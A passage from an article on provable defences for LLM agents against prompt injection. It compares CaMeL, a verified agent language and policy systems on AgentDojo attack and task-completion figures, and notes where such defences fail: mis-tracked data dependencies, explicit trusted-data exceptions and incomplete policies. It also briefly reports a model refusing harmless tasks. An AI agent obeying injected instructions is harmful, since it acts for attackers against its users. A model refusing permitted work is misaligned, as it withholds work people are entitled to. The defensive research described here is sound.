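With CaMeL on each agent, 0.2% of attacks still succeeded on average. With multi-CaMeL, none did.

The strongest models lost the least, perhaps because they plan better before seeing the data. Fable 5's task figures cover only the 45 harmless tasks it did not refuse, so its loss amounts to three tasks, which could be chance. GPT-5.5 lost 20 of 97 tasks.

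GPT-5.5 also resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so for this model the benchmark shows CaMeL's drawbacks but no security benefit. By the rule for failure-free miles, 949 failed attacks rule out a success rate above about 0.3%, but only for attacks like these. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that in a large public competition, attackers who could adapt their methods succeeded against every leading model tested. Benchmarks cannot measure the main value of a guarantee, which is protection against attacks they don't include.

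### Proving that the software enforces the rule

These defences work only if the software tracks data correctly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that CaMeL's software sometimes fails to record that one value depends on another, so it can treat an unsafe value as safe. CaMeL has no theorem that would rule out such errors.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and proved a form of probabilistic noninterference for every program in it. This means untrusted inputs cannot change the probabilities of trusted outputs, except by preventing the program from finishing. A computer has checked the proof, which covers the actual software that calls the language model.

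A programmer can still make an exception by marking untrusted data as trusted. These exceptions are explicit in the code, so a reviewer can find them, but each one weakens the guarantee. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded against an agent written in the language. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed.

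*SPA* (2026) identifies another weak point. When each tool has its own detailed policy, the guarantee depends on people having written every policy correctly and completely.

### What the protection costs

Proving seL4 took 25 to 30 person-years, but every system that uses the kernel can rely on the same proof. Builders still have to divide up their own software and often rewrite it. DARPA says the quadcopter team rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code. Klein and colleagues, several of whom developed seL4, say building such systems can now cost less than traditional testing.

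Once the work was done, isolation had very little downside for the helicopter, and the test pilots noticed no difference in how it flew. With agents, much of the burden falls on the user, because the agent fails at tasks it could otherwise have done.

The tests also differed. The HACMS red team had weeks to design attacks on one aircraft, with access to its source code. AgentDojo mostly repeats prepared attacks, so a perfect score on it is weaker evidence that a system would withstand a determined attacker.

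Better designs may reduce the number of tasks that isolation prevents agents from completing. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds, in an analysis that runs no language models, that giving sensitive tools only to particular agents can help. But some tasks require untrusted input to influence what the agent does. A helicopter can fly without its camera, whereas *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that agents may have good reason to follow instructions in outside documents. Someone who asks an agent to pay an attached bill wants the bill to determine who gets the money and how much. A rule that prevents a false bill from doing this also stops the agent from paying a real one.
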